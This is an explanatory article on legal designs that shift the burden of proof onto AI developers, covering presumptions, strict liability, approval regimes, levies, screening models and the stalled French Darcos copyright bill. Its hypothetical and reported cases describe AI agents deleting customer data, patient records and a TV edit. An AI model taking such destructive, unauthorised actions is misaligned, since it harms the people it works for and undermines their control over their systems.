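# Reversing the burden of proof for AI developers: legal designs and their effects

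## Burdens of proof, presumptions and default rules

A reversed burden of proof is a legal rule under which the maker of a product loses when the evidence is missing or inconclusive. Normally, someone who claims that a drug, a car or a computer program harmed them must prove it, and loses if they cannot. The law departs from this rule in several fields. Drug companies cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator has accepted their evidence that it is safe and works. In many European countries, buyers of phones and blank discs pay a small charge for private copying, whether or not they copy anything. In some product liability cases, courts presume a defect that nobody has proved.

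Legislators and legal scholars now ask whether rules of this kind should apply to companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). The question arises in copyright, where authors often cannot tell whether a company trained its model on their work. It also arises with dangerous capabilities, which are model abilities that could contribute to mass harm, such as helping with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. "Reversing the burden of proof" covers several different rules, though people tend to discuss them as one. The rules apply at different moments and relieve the claimant of different tasks, and a couple of the usual examples do not strictly reverse the burden.

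### Two burdens and a standard

The phrase "burden of proof" covers two duties, which the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005). Black's Law Dictionary, which the New York Courts quote in *What is burden of proof?*, defines the phrase by which litigant loses when there is no evidence on a question or the answer is too hard to find.

The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence for the court to consider an issue. For example, a tenant who says the landlord agreed to lower the rent needs at least a text message or a witness before a judge will consider the claim. This duty can shift between the parties during a trial. Under section 550 of the California Evidence Code (2009), it starts with the party who has to prove the fact, and at any later point it lies with whichever party would lose on that fact if no further evidence were presented.

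The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence leaves the decision-maker undecided. For example, if two drivers each swear that the other ran the red light, and no other evidence favours either account, the driver who sued gets no compensation.

Exact ties in the evidence are rare, as the Supreme Court remarked in *Schaffer*, but that case contained one. Brian Schaffer's parents thought a Maryland school district's education plan for their disabled son was inadequate, so they moved him to a private school and claimed the fees. An administrative judge found the evidence close, held that the parents bore the burden of persuasion, and ruled for the district. A federal court then placed the burden on the district. The administrative judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence in perfect balance, and ruled for the parents because the burden had moved. The Supreme Court eventually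 put the burden back on the parents, as the party seeking relief.

American law normally puts the burden of proof on the party making a claim. Under section 500 of the California Evidence Code, each party must prove the facts essential to its own claim or defence, and Congress adopted a similar default for administrative hearings. Defendants often carry the burden on particular defences or exemptions, but the Supreme Court has called decisions that put the whole burden on the opposing side from the outset "extremely rare". The US Department of Labor once used a narrower "true doubt" rule, under which a worker claiming benefits for black lung disease won if the evidence was evenly balanced. The Court struck down that rule in 1994, in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries*, because it conflicted with the default Congress had set.

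A separate rule, the standard of proof, sets how convincing the evidence must be. According to *The Legal Concept of Evidence*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a civil claimant must usually show a probability above 0.5 that the claim is true. Courts refuse to put a number on the criminal standard, "beyond reasonable doubt", though scholars often assume 0.9 or 0.95. American law also has an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence".

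One way to derive such thresholds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to the legal scholar Kaplan, starts from the cost of the two possible mistakes. Let A be the cost of clearing a defendant who is in fact liable, and B the cost of holding liable one who is not. The court should then find against the defendant only if the probability of liability exceeds

1 / (1 + A/B).

If wrongly finding against the defendant is as bad as wrongly finding for the defendant, the threshold of proof is a probability of one half, the civil standard. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.9. The same calculation applies to a regulator, whose two possible errors are false approval (letting a harmful product through) and false refusal (keeping a good one out).

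Courts look for more than a high probability. Suppose a bus injures a man at night, and all he can show about its owner is that the Blue Bus Company runs 75% of the town's buses. The probability that the bus was the company's is 0.75, which is above one half, yet most lawyers agree that he should lose. Some philosophers explain this by saying that evidence must justify outright belief, others by saying that it must give the court knowledge. A market share alone arguably does neither.

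*Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) shows that even if a claimant must prove a claim to a probability above 50%, it does not follow that the defendant should win when neither side presents evidence. (The paper uses "burden of proof" to mean the burden of production.) If both parties have an undisputed videotape of the accident, and both expect the claimant to win if nobody plays it, a defendant whom the tape cleared would play it. When nobody does, the court can infer that the tape supports the claimant, whether the standard is 1% or 99%. In the model, the party with the burden presents the evidence exactly when it helps their case, and the opponent presents nothing. The burden therefore affects who presents evidence, as well as who wins the rare tie. The model assumes that both sides know what the evidence contains and can present it cheaply. That may well be false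 in a dispute about software, where only one side may have the relevant logs, or the logs may no longer exist.

### Presumptions, weak, strong and conclusive

Under section 600 of the California Evidence Code, a presumption is an assumption of fact that the law requires a court to make once someone has established another fact (the triggering fact). For example, if a sender shows that a letter was correctly addressed and properly mailed, section 641 requires the court to presume that it arrived.

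A rebuttable presumption treats a fact as true until the other side rebuts it, and what the other side must do depends on the type of presumption. California puts the presumption that a mailed letter was received in the weaker of two classes. Once the addressee produces evidence that could support a finding of non-delivery, the presumption drops away and the court weighs the evidence without it. A presumption in the stronger class also shifts the burden of persuasion, so the other side must prove the presumed fact false. California reserves this class for rules that serve a wider policy, such as the validity of marriage or the stability of property titles. Under *Rule 301* of the Federal Rules of Evidence, American federal courts use the weaker form unless a statute or another rule provides otherwise. A developer facing the weaker form is at risk from the presumption only if it offers no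 evidence to rebut it, whereas under the stronger form it can produce substantial evidence and still lose because that evidence is inconclusive.

Presumptions can also favour software. Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that computers work correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, a British government press release, linked the limits of that rule to the Horizon scandal, in which courts wrongly convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters after faults in the Post Office's accounting system. According to *The presumption that computers are reliable*, in the barristers' magazine Counsel, the presumption is in principle easy to rebut, and after a successful challenge the party relying on the computer record must prove its reliability. The presumption still applied in March 2026, when a member of the House of Lords called it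 an "absurdity" in the *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), recorded by Parallel Parliament.

An irrebuttable (or conclusive) presumption admits no contrary evidence. The encyclopedia entry *Irrebuttable Presumption* gives the minimum driving age as an example: a ban on driving under sixteen treats every fifteen-year-old as unfit to drive, including those who would drive well. Such a rule is worded as a presumption, but it does not regulate proof. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Michael H. v. Gerald D.* (1989), Justice Antonin Scalia considered a California law that presumed a husband to be the father of his wife's child. Only the husband or wife could contest this, and only in limited circumstances. Another man had a blood test showing a 98.07% probability that he was the father, but he could not use it to rebut the presumption. Scalia viewed the law as a substantive rule that made biological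 paternity generally irrelevant in such families.

### Four questions to ask of any reversed burden

Four questions are enough to describe most of these rules:

1. What triggers the rule?
2. What does the law then presume?
3. What evidence rebuts the presumption?
4. What follows if nobody offers any?

Hiller and Sewell (2025), in *Presumptions of AI Malfunction*, propose that American courts presume an advanced AI system malfunctions, in the sense of being biased or flawed, if it is opaque and used to make consequential decisions about individuals. The developer or vendor may rebut the presumption by explaining how the system reaches its decisions. Because the type of system and its use trigger the presumption, a rejected job applicant would not first have to find the error that led to the rejection.

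Copyright proposals work in a similar way. A presumption of use treats a protected work as used by an AI provider unless the provider shows that it was not. The proposals differ in what triggers the presumption, which might require a particular sign of use or very little.

Strict liability, or liability for damage caused whether or not the defendant was careless, is often listed alongside presumptions of carelessness. It makes carelessness irrelevant, so a developer gains nothing by proving how careful it was. The claimant must still prove causation and damage, and loses if the evidence on either is missing. Strict liability can also be combined with presumptions. In the European Union, the Council of the European Union (2024) extended no-fault liability for defective products to software, and that regime includes presumptions about defect and causation.

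A levy is a fixed charge on a product for uses that the law presumes to occur. *European Ruling Could Reshape Collective Copyright Levy System* (Intellectual Property Watch, 2010) described the European arrangement, which charges the businesses that supply copying equipment because finding and billing each person who copies privately is impractical. The ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Padawan* judgment, allowed governments to presume that private buyers make full use of a device's copying functions, without having to show that they had copied anything. A private buyer cannot avoid the levy by proving that they made no copies, but equipment that suppliers do not offer to private users, and that is clearly reserved for other purposes, should bear no levy.

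An approval regime forbids release until a regulator accepts the developer's evidence. The regulator therefore assesses possible harms before anyone has used the product, whereas a presumption in court applies after someone alleges a particular harm or infringement.

### One case under five rules

AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, have already deleted data in disputed circumstances. Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that an agent deleted three months of customer data at the company PocketOS in nine seconds. The company's founder blamed the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus, among others, while many people online blamed him. *Cruce de cables* (Wicho, 2026), which appears to describe the same incident, reported that the loss was temporary. Tom's Hardware covered a similar loss at a television production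 in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys an AI agent to organize its archive. A command from the agent's account deletes thousands of patient records and the activity log. The model may have misread an instruction, the hospital's staff may have given it permissions that the manual warned against, or an intruder may have stolen its password. The hospital wants the developer to pay for rebuilding the archive.

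Under ordinary negligence the hospital must prove that the developer was careless, that the carelessness caused the deletion, and what the loss was. Section 521 of the California Evidence Code puts the burden of proving a lack of care on whoever alleges it, so the hospital loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The hospital might invoke *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a court presume carelessness from the accident itself, as when a surgeon leaves an instrument inside a patient. It would have to persuade the court that agents rarely delete archives unless their developer was careless, which is harder because the hospital itself controlled the permissions. California also treats this as a weaker kind of presumption, which the developer can meet with evidence of its precautions. The hospital then wins only if the jury finds carelessness more probable than not.

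Under a presumed-defect rule, the hospital must prove only its loss and the facts that trigger the presumption. In the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the triggers include an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, a failure to disclose relevant evidence, and excessive difficulty of proof combined with a likely defect. If the hospital cannot prove a trigger, it loses. Once it has proved one, the developer must show that the agent was not defective or that something else caused the deletion, and loses if the evidence settles neither. This hospital could not use the directive, which compensates only natural persons and excludes data used for professional purposes, but a patient injured because a record was missing might be able to.

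Under strict liability, the hospital must prove that the agent deleted the records, rather than an intruder using the agent's account, and that the deletion caused the loss. If it does, the developer pays, even if no one ever finds out why the agent misbehaved. If the missing log makes it impossible to tell whether the agent or an intruder deleted the records, the hospital loses.

Prior approval would have required the developer to show the regulator, months earlier, that the agent was safe enough for hospital archives. If the developer had failed to do so, the agent would never have been on sale, and the developer would have borne the consequences of the missing evidence. Once the regulator has approved the agent and the records are gone, the regime does not by itself compensate the hospital. The regulator may withdraw the approval or demand new tests, but the hospital has to sue for compensation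 under whichever liability rule applies. That rule determines which side loses the case if the cause stays unknown.

In a levy-funded compensation scheme, every seller of AI agents pays a fixed charge into a common fund. To be paid, the hospital must show that it used a covered agent, that it suffered a covered kind of loss, and how large the loss was. Whether the scheme covers a deletion by an intruder depends on how its drafters define a covered loss. If the definition includes any deletion through an agent's account, the fund pays even if no one can establish the cause. The cost then falls on all the sellers, and on their customers through higher prices, while the agent's developer pays no more than its competitors.

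### The designs compared

| Design | Trigger | What the law presumes | What rebuts it | If nobody offers evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence (the default) | None | Nothing | Nothing to rebut | Claimant loses |
| Presumption of use | A sign of use, or less, depending on the law | The AI provider used the protected work | Proof that it did not | Provider loses if the trigger is present |
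| Presumed defect or causation | For example, an obvious malfunction or a failure to disclose evidence | A defect, a causal link, or both | Evidence of a sound product or another cause | Developer loses if the trigger is present; otherwise claimant loses |
| Strict liability | Damage that the claimant traces to the product | Nothing; carelessness is irrelevant | Proof of care does not help | Claimant loses |
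| Approval regime | A plan to release the product | The product is not yet fit for release | Evidence that the regulator accepts | Product stays off the market |
| Levy | Sale of a covered product | The use, or the risk, that the charge pays for | Mostly nothing; some categories are exempt | Seller still owes the charge |

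## Reasons for placing the burden on the developer

The general argument for a reversed burden has three premises. First, the developer holds the evidence about its product or can produce it more cheaply than anyone else. Second, the developer should not benefit from withholding that evidence. Third, where the possible harm is grave, releasing a harmful product is worse than refusing a safe one, so the developer should lose when doubt remains. The first two premises mainly concern the burden of production, while the third mainly concerns the burden of persuasion and the standard of proof, so someone can accept part of the argument and reject the rest.

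### Who can produce the evidence cheaply

Hay and Spier model a court that wants the parties to spend as little as possible on presenting evidence. The party with the burden presents evidence only when it helps, so the expected cost of burdening the claimant is the chance of wrongdoing times the claimant's cost of proving it. The court should burden the claimant when

chance of wrongdoing × claimant's cost < chance of compliance × defendant's cost,

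and the defendant otherwise. The court estimates both chances from what it already knows about the case.

Courts already accept several reversals of the burden of proof because one side can produce the evidence more easily. American taxpayers carry the burden in the tax court, even though the tax authority brings the claim, because they know their own finances. If goods are damaged in a warehouse, courts presume that the warehouse operator was careless. A debtor who claims to have paid must prove it, since keeping a receipt is easy. An AI developer is in a similar position because it holds its own training records, test results and logs. Discovery, which lets each side demand documents from the other, only partly reduces this advantage, because a claimant who does not know which files matter may have to demand and search all of them.

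The same formula also supports an objection to reversing the burden. If most developers obey the law, a reversed burden makes many innocent ones pay to prove their compliance. In Hay and Spier's example, the claimant's costs are 50% higher than the defendant's and 90% of people comply with the law. The claimant should still carry the burden unless the known facts are more than six times as likely to follow from wrongdoing as from compliance. Without such facts, the claimant's costs would have to be over nine times the defendant's before a reversal saved money. That could be true of an author trying to reconstruct a training dataset from outside the company, but it is probably false for a customer who can read the product's logs. This is a good reason to require a triggering fact that makes wrongdoing more likely before the burden moves. A reversed burden also encourages weak claims, because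 a defendant that must pay to prove its innocence will pay something to settle.

Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, raises a more basic difficulty, which is that lawsuits also influence how people behave before any dispute arises. Sanchirico finds that when a dispute concerns one party's own conduct, placing the burden on the other party gives the strongest incentives. This implies that a court deciding whether a developer was careless should leave the burden with the claimant. Hay and Spier find that who bears the burden does not affect how careful a defendant is, but only if the law demands an efficient level of care and evidence is inexpensive and available to both sides. That assumption about evidence is doubtful for software. Sanchirico's finding therefore counts against presumptions of carelessness, but it is a weaker objection to approval regimes,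 where the question is what a product will do in future.

The state could also gather the evidence itself. Hay and Spier point out that a court that does this must investigate every case, while a well-informed party gathers evidence only when it supports that party's side. Similarly, a public laboratory that tested every new product would spend money on some that their developers already knew would fail. Leaving the tests to developers avoids that waste, but it also lets them choose which evidence to present.

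### What silence reveals

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a salesman who knows more about a product than the buyer does. The salesman may withhold information but cannot lie, for instance because the law punishes false advertising. Suppose four developers have measured their products' failure rates, which are 1%, 2%, 3% and 4%. Buyers know the four rates but not which developer has which. If every developer stays silent, buyers expect a failure rate of 2.5% from each, so the developers at 1% and 2% do better by publishing. Buyers then expect 3.5% from the remaining two, so the developer at 3% publishes as well. Only the worst developer stays silent, and buyers can work out that its rate is 4%.

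Milgrom proves that when buyers can detect withholding and communication costs nothing, they assume any withheld information is unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything relevant to the purchase.

A legal rule can help because buyers' suspicion does not always make developers disclose what they know. Many of the people a product harms never bought it, so their suspicion has no effect on sales. An ordinary court also cannot be as suspicious as Milgrom's buyer, who takes silence as a sign of bad results. A claimant with no evidence loses, so a developer with bad test results often does best by keeping quiet. A reversed burden requires the court or regulator to treat silence the way the buyer does.

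The argument depends on knowing that a developer is withholding something. From outside, a company that never tested its product looks the same as one that tested it and hid the results. If a court excuses silence whenever no results exist, developers can avoid bad results by not testing. But a court that never excuses silence will penalize some developers with sound products who lost their logs or could not afford the test, a risk that falls hardest on small firms. An approval regime accepts that risk. Requiring developers to register tests before running them would reduce the problem, because a regulator could then see which results were missing.

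Partial disclosure is harder to deal with. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only some of the data, and the salesman shows the most favourable part. The buyer correctly infers that the remaining data are no better than the worst item shown, but still learns less than under full disclosure. A regulator with time to read only twenty of a developer's two hundred test reports would be in much the same position.

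A developer that designs its own test has a further advantage, even if it must publish every result. Suppose that 30% of products are safe, and that a regulator approves any product at least as likely to be safe as harmful. A developer could design a test that passes every safe product and three in seven harmful ones. Then 60% of products would pass, and half of those would be harmful. The regulator would approve every product that passed, even knowing exactly how the test works, because each would have an even chance of being safe. A stricter standard would reduce this advantage. If the regulator required a 99% probability of safety, a test that passed every safe product could pass only about 0.4% of the harmful ones.

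### The release threshold

Suppose a product brings a benefit B if it is safe and causes a loss L if it is harmful, and let p be the probability that it is harmful. Refusing the product brings neither. On average, releasing it is worth (1 − p) × B − p × L, which is positive only if

p < B / (B + L).

If B is 1 and L is 99, release makes sense only when the probability of harm is below 1%.

In *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, Kaplow (2013) reaches the same rule for decisions about future conduct, such as approving drugs, permitting mergers or licensing nuclear power plants. An authority should prohibit an activity when the probability that it is harmful times the gain from stopping a harmful activity exceeds the probability that it is harmless times the loss from stopping a harmless one. The authority may therefore be right to refuse a nuclear plant a licence even if the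 probability of disaster is small. Kaplow compares this to a doctor whose patient has a 20% chance of having a fatal condition. If the treatment is cheap and fairly harmless, the doctor should treat the patient even if the only available test is useless.

The rule can also favour release. In another of Kaplow's examples, an activity is initially 80% likely to be harmful, but wrongly prohibiting it would be a hundred times as bad as wrongly allowing it. New evidence is ten times as likely if the activity is harmful as if it is harmless. This raises the probability of harm to about 98%, but the authority should still permit the activity because the threshold for prohibiting it is about 99%. The premise about grave harm can therefore justify a reversed burden only where L is much larger than B, which is plausible for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon but not for one that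 sorts holiday photographs.

A practical objection is that nobody knows L. With B fixed at 1, the threshold is 10% if L is 9, 1% if L is 99 and 0.1% if L is 999. Estimates of mass harm can differ by a factor of ten or more, so whoever estimates the loss may decide the case before the developer has presented any evidence. The formula also covers only products that someone has already developed. Kaplow, in *Burden of proof* (2012), distinguishes deterrence, which discourages harmful acts, from chilling, which discourages good ones because people fear a mistaken ruling. A strict threshold can chill research into products that would have been safe, so the regulator never sees them.

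### When the evidence is thin

The threshold sets how low the probability of harm must be. The burden of persuasion matters when the evidence cannot settle whether it is that low. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and experts who have read all the tests can say only that the probability of harm is somewhere between 0.1% and 10%. Neither the developer nor the regulator could then prove its case, so the product stays off the market if the developer must show that the probability is below 1%, and goes on sale if the regulator must show that it is above 1%.

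If more testing narrows the range to between 0.1% and 0.5%, the product goes on sale whoever carries the burden. If the range narrows to between 3% and 5%, the product stays off the market under either rule. The burden of persuasion therefore matters most for new products, about which people know least. Exact ties in court may be rare, but an inconclusive range is common with a new technology.

A regulator could avoid the problem by insisting on a single best estimate. Kaplow's formula does this by starting from how often similar activities have proved harmful and adjusting for the evidence. This is reasonable for a drug of a familiar type, but the first product of its kind has no such record, so the choice of starting estimate can determine the result much as the burden of proof would.

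### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known general argument for acting before the evidence is complete. A mild version, in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions reverse the burden by requiring anyone who proposes a risky activity to prove that it is safe.

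American regulators applied different burdens to old and new risks well before then. *Exorcists versus Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, a 1983 article in the archive of the Cato Institute, describes one system in which an agency sets standards for old risks, and another in which a company must get permission before introducing a new one. Courts strike down the standards for old risks if the scientific evidence is inadequate. The workplace safety agency and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulated chemically similar toxins in these two ways.

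The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version of the principle, which forbids any step not first proven safe, blocks every option, because inaction carries risks too. Refusing a drug exposes patients to their disease, and refusing a nuclear plant may mean burning more coal. AIDS activists complained about American drug approval on similar grounds, and *Reforming FDA Policy*, another article in the Cato Institute archive, agreed with them that a long and inflexible process endangers sick people. Treating new risks differently from old ones makes the problem worse, since a new product may have to wait for permission while the more dangerous one it would replace stays on sale.

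One reply is to count the harm of going without a product as part of B. If the product in the earlier example replaced something dangerous, its benefit might be 33 instead of 1. With L still at 99, the threshold would rise from 1% to 25%. A regulator who calculates this way compares two risks and can reach a decision. Another reply is to limit the principle to catastrophes, and Sunstein himself accepts some precaution against those.

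These replies work only for a reversed burden with a threshold above zero. If the possible loss is treated as unlimited, the threshold falls to zero and no evidence could ever justify release. By the same reasoning, someone who considered the loss from delay unlimited could argue that a regulator should never refuse a release.

### Proving a negative

No number of tests can show that a product will never cause harm, and developers sometimes object to the burden of proof on that ground. But most other facts cannot be proved conclusively either, and courts convict people of murder without certainty. Kaplow notes that real evidence hardly ever makes one answer certain and the other impossible, because evidence can be mistaken or deceptive.

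The law can require developers to establish an upper bound on the risk. If a product fails at a rate r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)^n. That chance drops to 5% when r is about 3/n. A developer with 300 trials and no failures can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. With 30 failure-free trials the bound is about 10%, and with 3,000 it is about 0.1%.

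The objection is still partly valid for rare disasters. Bounding a failure rate at one in a million by this method takes about three million trials without a failure. The trials must also resemble real use, and people who deliberately misuse a product will look for situations that its developer did not test. If tests of AI models cannot meet these conditions, a law that formally requires a bounded risk may in practice be a ban.

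### The screening condition

A regulator's standard also affects which developers apply in the first place. Consider a developer that knows its product is bad. Let C be the cost of the required test, V the profit from approval, and α the false-approval rate, meaning the chance that a bad product passes by luck. On average, applying earns α × V − C. To keep such developers away, the regulator must make this negative:

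α < C / V.

To make bad applications unprofitable for a product worth 1 billion dollars, the regulator must keep the false-approval rate below 5% if the test costs 50 million dollars, and below 0.2% if it costs 2 million. If the regulator kept a 5% rate with the cheaper test, developers would earn an average of 48 million dollars per bad application.

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, show how a larger reward for approval can lead companies to seek it for drugs they know are useless. In their example, a trial costs 10 million dollars and passes 80% of effective drugs and 5% of ineffective ones. If approval is worth 100 million dollars, a company that knows its drug is useless would lose 5 million on average by applying, so it doesn't apply. If approval is worth 1 billion, the company would gain 40 million on average, so it applies. With twenty useless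 drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would then be useless. Lowering the false-approval rate to 0.5% would make applying with a useless drug unprofitable again.

In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, Tetenov (2014) uses the condition to explain why regulators demand such strong statistical evidence. If the only aim were to balance false approvals against false refusals, a 5% test would make sense when a false approval is 19 times as bad as a false refusal, and a 1% test when it is 99 times as bad. Tetenov considers those ratios rather large for many problems. Screening justifies strict tests without relying on these ratios, because good ideas are scarce and anyone can produce bad ones. This reasoning supports a reversed burden even for products that could not cause a catastrophe.

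The screening argument does not always support a stricter test. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) puts the necessary significance level at around 15% for an average Phase III trial, the large trial that normally precedes a drug's approval. The usual 5% level is stricter. According to Bates and colleagues, a test stricter than C / V, the trial's cost divided by the profit from approval, rejects more good drugs than screening requires. But they also find that for very profitable drugs, loose standards can make it profitable to test a placebo. Their calculation assumes a trial costing 50 million dollars, because a company that knew its drug was ineffective would choose a cheap one.

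The main difficulty for software is that tests may be cheap compared with the product. A regulator could lower the false-approval rate, charge a fee to raise the cost of applying (C), or rely on liability to reduce what a bad product earns after approval. But fees also deter developers of good products with small markets. If a good product passes 80% of the time and an application costs $50 million, applying is profitable only when approval is worth more than $62.5 million.

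Repeated attempts need not weaken the condition if each one costs the full C, but cheap reruns do. If a developer can rerun an automated test for 10,000 dollars until its billion-dollar product passes, the false-approval rate per run must be below 0.001%. Similarly, a developer that tests ten claims in one trial, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, has about a 40% chance that at least one passes. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus conclude in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* that a regulator should tighten the standard for multiple claims to the extent that research costs do not rise with the number of claims tested. If costs rise in proportion to that number, no correction is necessary.

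The basic model assumes that developers know whether their products are bad, which is often untrue, and later work relaxes this assumption. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, give applicants private beliefs instead of knowledge, derive the approval threshold that best balances the two errors, and check the model against data on drug approvals. In *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), the regulator offers several tests at different prices, so that an applicant's choice reveals how confident it is. Bates and colleagues show that risk-averse developers with bad products still do not apply, but that some with good products may not apply either.

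No choice of C and α will deter a developer that sincerely believes its harmful product is safe, because such a developer expects to pass and will apply under almost any standard. Screening works against bluffing, but protection against honest mistakes depends on how well the test detects harm and where the regulator sets the release threshold. Honest mistakes may be the larger worry with dangerous capabilities, because a developer can train a model without knowing everything the model can do.

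## Presuming that an AI model was trained on protected works

To win a copyright claim, an author who suspects that a company trained a model on her novel must normally prove that the company copied it, but any copy would be in a private dataset. In December 2025, six French senators tabled a bill that would relieve authors of much of this burden. Courts would presume that an AI provider had used a protected work if any indication made that use plausible. The bill is usually called the Darcos bill, after its lead sponsor, Laure Darcos.

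### What authors can see

The EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright*, the summary should name the provider's crawlers, the large public datasets it used, and the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped. Small companies need only list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. An illustrator whose website falls outside the top 10% learns nothing from this, and one whose website is listed still cannot tell which pictures the provider copied.

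A 2019 European directive allows text and data mining (automated copying and analysis of large amounts of content), even for commercial purposes, unless the rightsholder has opted out by reserving the rights. Maurel (2026), the deputy responsible for the bill in the National Assembly, objects in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles* that authors cannot check whether a provider respected their opt-out. Licences are also rare, and barely exist outside the press. OpenAI signed one with the newspaper Le Monde in 2024, and the French AI company Mistral signed one with Agence France-Presse in 2025. Two ministries opened talks between rightsholders and AI companies in June 2025, but the talks failed.

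French judges can already infer a fact from circumstantial evidence if the signs are serious, precise and consistent with one another, but the bill would accept weaker evidence.

### The French bill, clause by clause

The Assemblée nationale's version of the *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026) would add one article, L. 331-4-1, to the Intellectual Property Code. The article opens with "unless proven otherwise", which makes the presumption rebuttable, and applies "in any civil dispute", which excludes criminal cases.

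The court presumes that the provider "used" the work. The senators originally wrote "exploited" but changed the word on the advice of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which also reviews draft laws. Its *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026) pointed out that "exploited" overlaps with the right of reproduction, which only the EU may define.

The presumption applies to providers of both models and systems. A small company that builds a legal chatbot on someone else's model is a system provider, and may never have seen the training data. The company could bring the model's provider into the case and pass on the liability. An author could also sue the model's provider from the start.

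An "indication" that makes the use of a protected work plausible triggers the presumption. The indication can relate to the system's development, deployment or output. The Conseil d'État's examples include the system's answers, expert reports, scientific articles, the provider's own public statements, and documents disclosed in foreign lawsuits. A single indication can be enough. Maurel would also count proof that a provider had used pirate libraries, a model's ability to recite a book, and output "in the style of" an artist, such as the images imitating the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli that spread online in March 2025.

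These signs vary widely in strength. A model that recites three pages of a novel was almost certainly trained on its text. A model that draws in the Ghibli style has learned from something similar, but that could be fan art, so the picture is weak evidence that the provider copied any particular frame. The lawyer Alexandre Rudoni, in Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), warns that works of the same genre or period nearly always resemble each other, so a resemblance test would nearly always be met. The law firm Dreyfus expects courts to be stricter and to distinguish copying protected elements from copying a style or an idea, but the proposed article doesn't require them to. The deputy Thevenot (2026), in *Amendement n° AC15*, proposed requiring a body of consistent and serious indications, but the committee adopted the article unchanged.

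Once the presumption applies, the provider must show that it did not use the work. It can produce its own records or ask for a court-appointed expert, who can examine the records without exposing trade secrets. Dreyfus also lists licences and copyright exceptions as ways to rebut the presumption, but a provider that relies on either is arguing that the use was lawful, which does not disprove the use.

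It is less clear what happens if the provider's evidence is inconclusive. "Unless proven otherwise" suggests that the provider loses, in which case the bill shifts the burden of persuasion. But the Conseil d'État wrote that the mechanism does not place the burden absolutely on either party, and that the judge decides after weighing everything. For a company with incomplete logs, the outcome could depend on which reading is right.

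The article would also apply to pending cases, and to providers anywhere in the world if the alleged harm occurred in France.

### How the bill stalled

The Conseil d'État gave its opinion on 19 March 2026 and found no obstacle to the bill in the constitution or European law. The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 8 April. On 2 June the National Assembly's culture committee approved the same text. Maurel had proposed no changes, because a bill becomes law only when both chambers adopt identical wording. He thought passing the bill unamended was the only way to finish before Parliament suspends its work for the 2027 presidential election.

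The full Assembly has not voted on the bill. It was due for debate on 11 June, but deputies filed more than a hundred amendments, most of them from President Macron's party, Renaissance (Szczepanski, *Darcos Bill*). LaScam, an authors' society, accused the former prime minister Gabriel Attal of organizing the bill's abandonment with the culture minister's approval (Burnod, 2026, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*).

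The Socialist group then put the bill on the agenda for 19 November, a day reserved for its own proposals, but the bill slipped to seventh place on that agenda. On 18 November, the culture committee backed a compromise amendment, according to Burnod (2026) in *PPL Darcos*. Deputies from the far-right National Rally responded by proposing a series of changes to the amendment, which Burnod described as another attempt to slow the bill down. The Assembly ran out of time to examine the bill (Journal du Net, *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*, 2026).

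As of early December 2026, the presumption is still a proposal. The compromise may have made the bill harder to pass quickly, since an amended version would have to go back to the Senate.

### Presumptions triggered by a failure to disclose

The European Parliament has endorsed a different trigger. Its resolution of 10 March 2026, passed by 460 votes to 71 with 88 abstentions, calls for a rebuttable presumption of use when an AI provider is not completely transparent. The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) defines transparency as an itemised list of every protected work used in training. A provider that published such a list would avoid the presumption, whereas under the French bill even a very open provider could face it.

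*Amendement n° AC9*, by the deputy Bothorel (2026), proposed a similar-sounding rule for France, under which the presumption would not apply to providers that meet the AI Act's transparency duties. But those duties require only the summary. A provider could satisfy them by naming the top 10% of its domains, which would not help the illustrator whose domain falls outside that group. The committee rejected the amendment.

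In other respects the Parliament's design is harsher than the French one. The presumption carries all the legal consequences of infringement, and a provider that loses would pay the rightsholder's reasonable legal costs. However, the resolution is not binding, and the European Commission does not mention the presumption in its written reply. The Commission promises to investigate ways to help rightsholders enforce their rights, to consider new ways for them to obtain information, and to review the 2019 directive.

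In the United States, the proposed TRAIN Act (Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act) would let a copyright owner request a subpoena from a court clerk if she believes in good faith that a developer trained a model on her work. The subpoena would order the developer to hand over copies of the works it used or records that identify them. If the developer ignored the subpoena, courts would presume that it had copied her work. Senator Peter Welch reintroduced the bill in July 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

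| Proposal | Trigger | How a provider avoids the presumption | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
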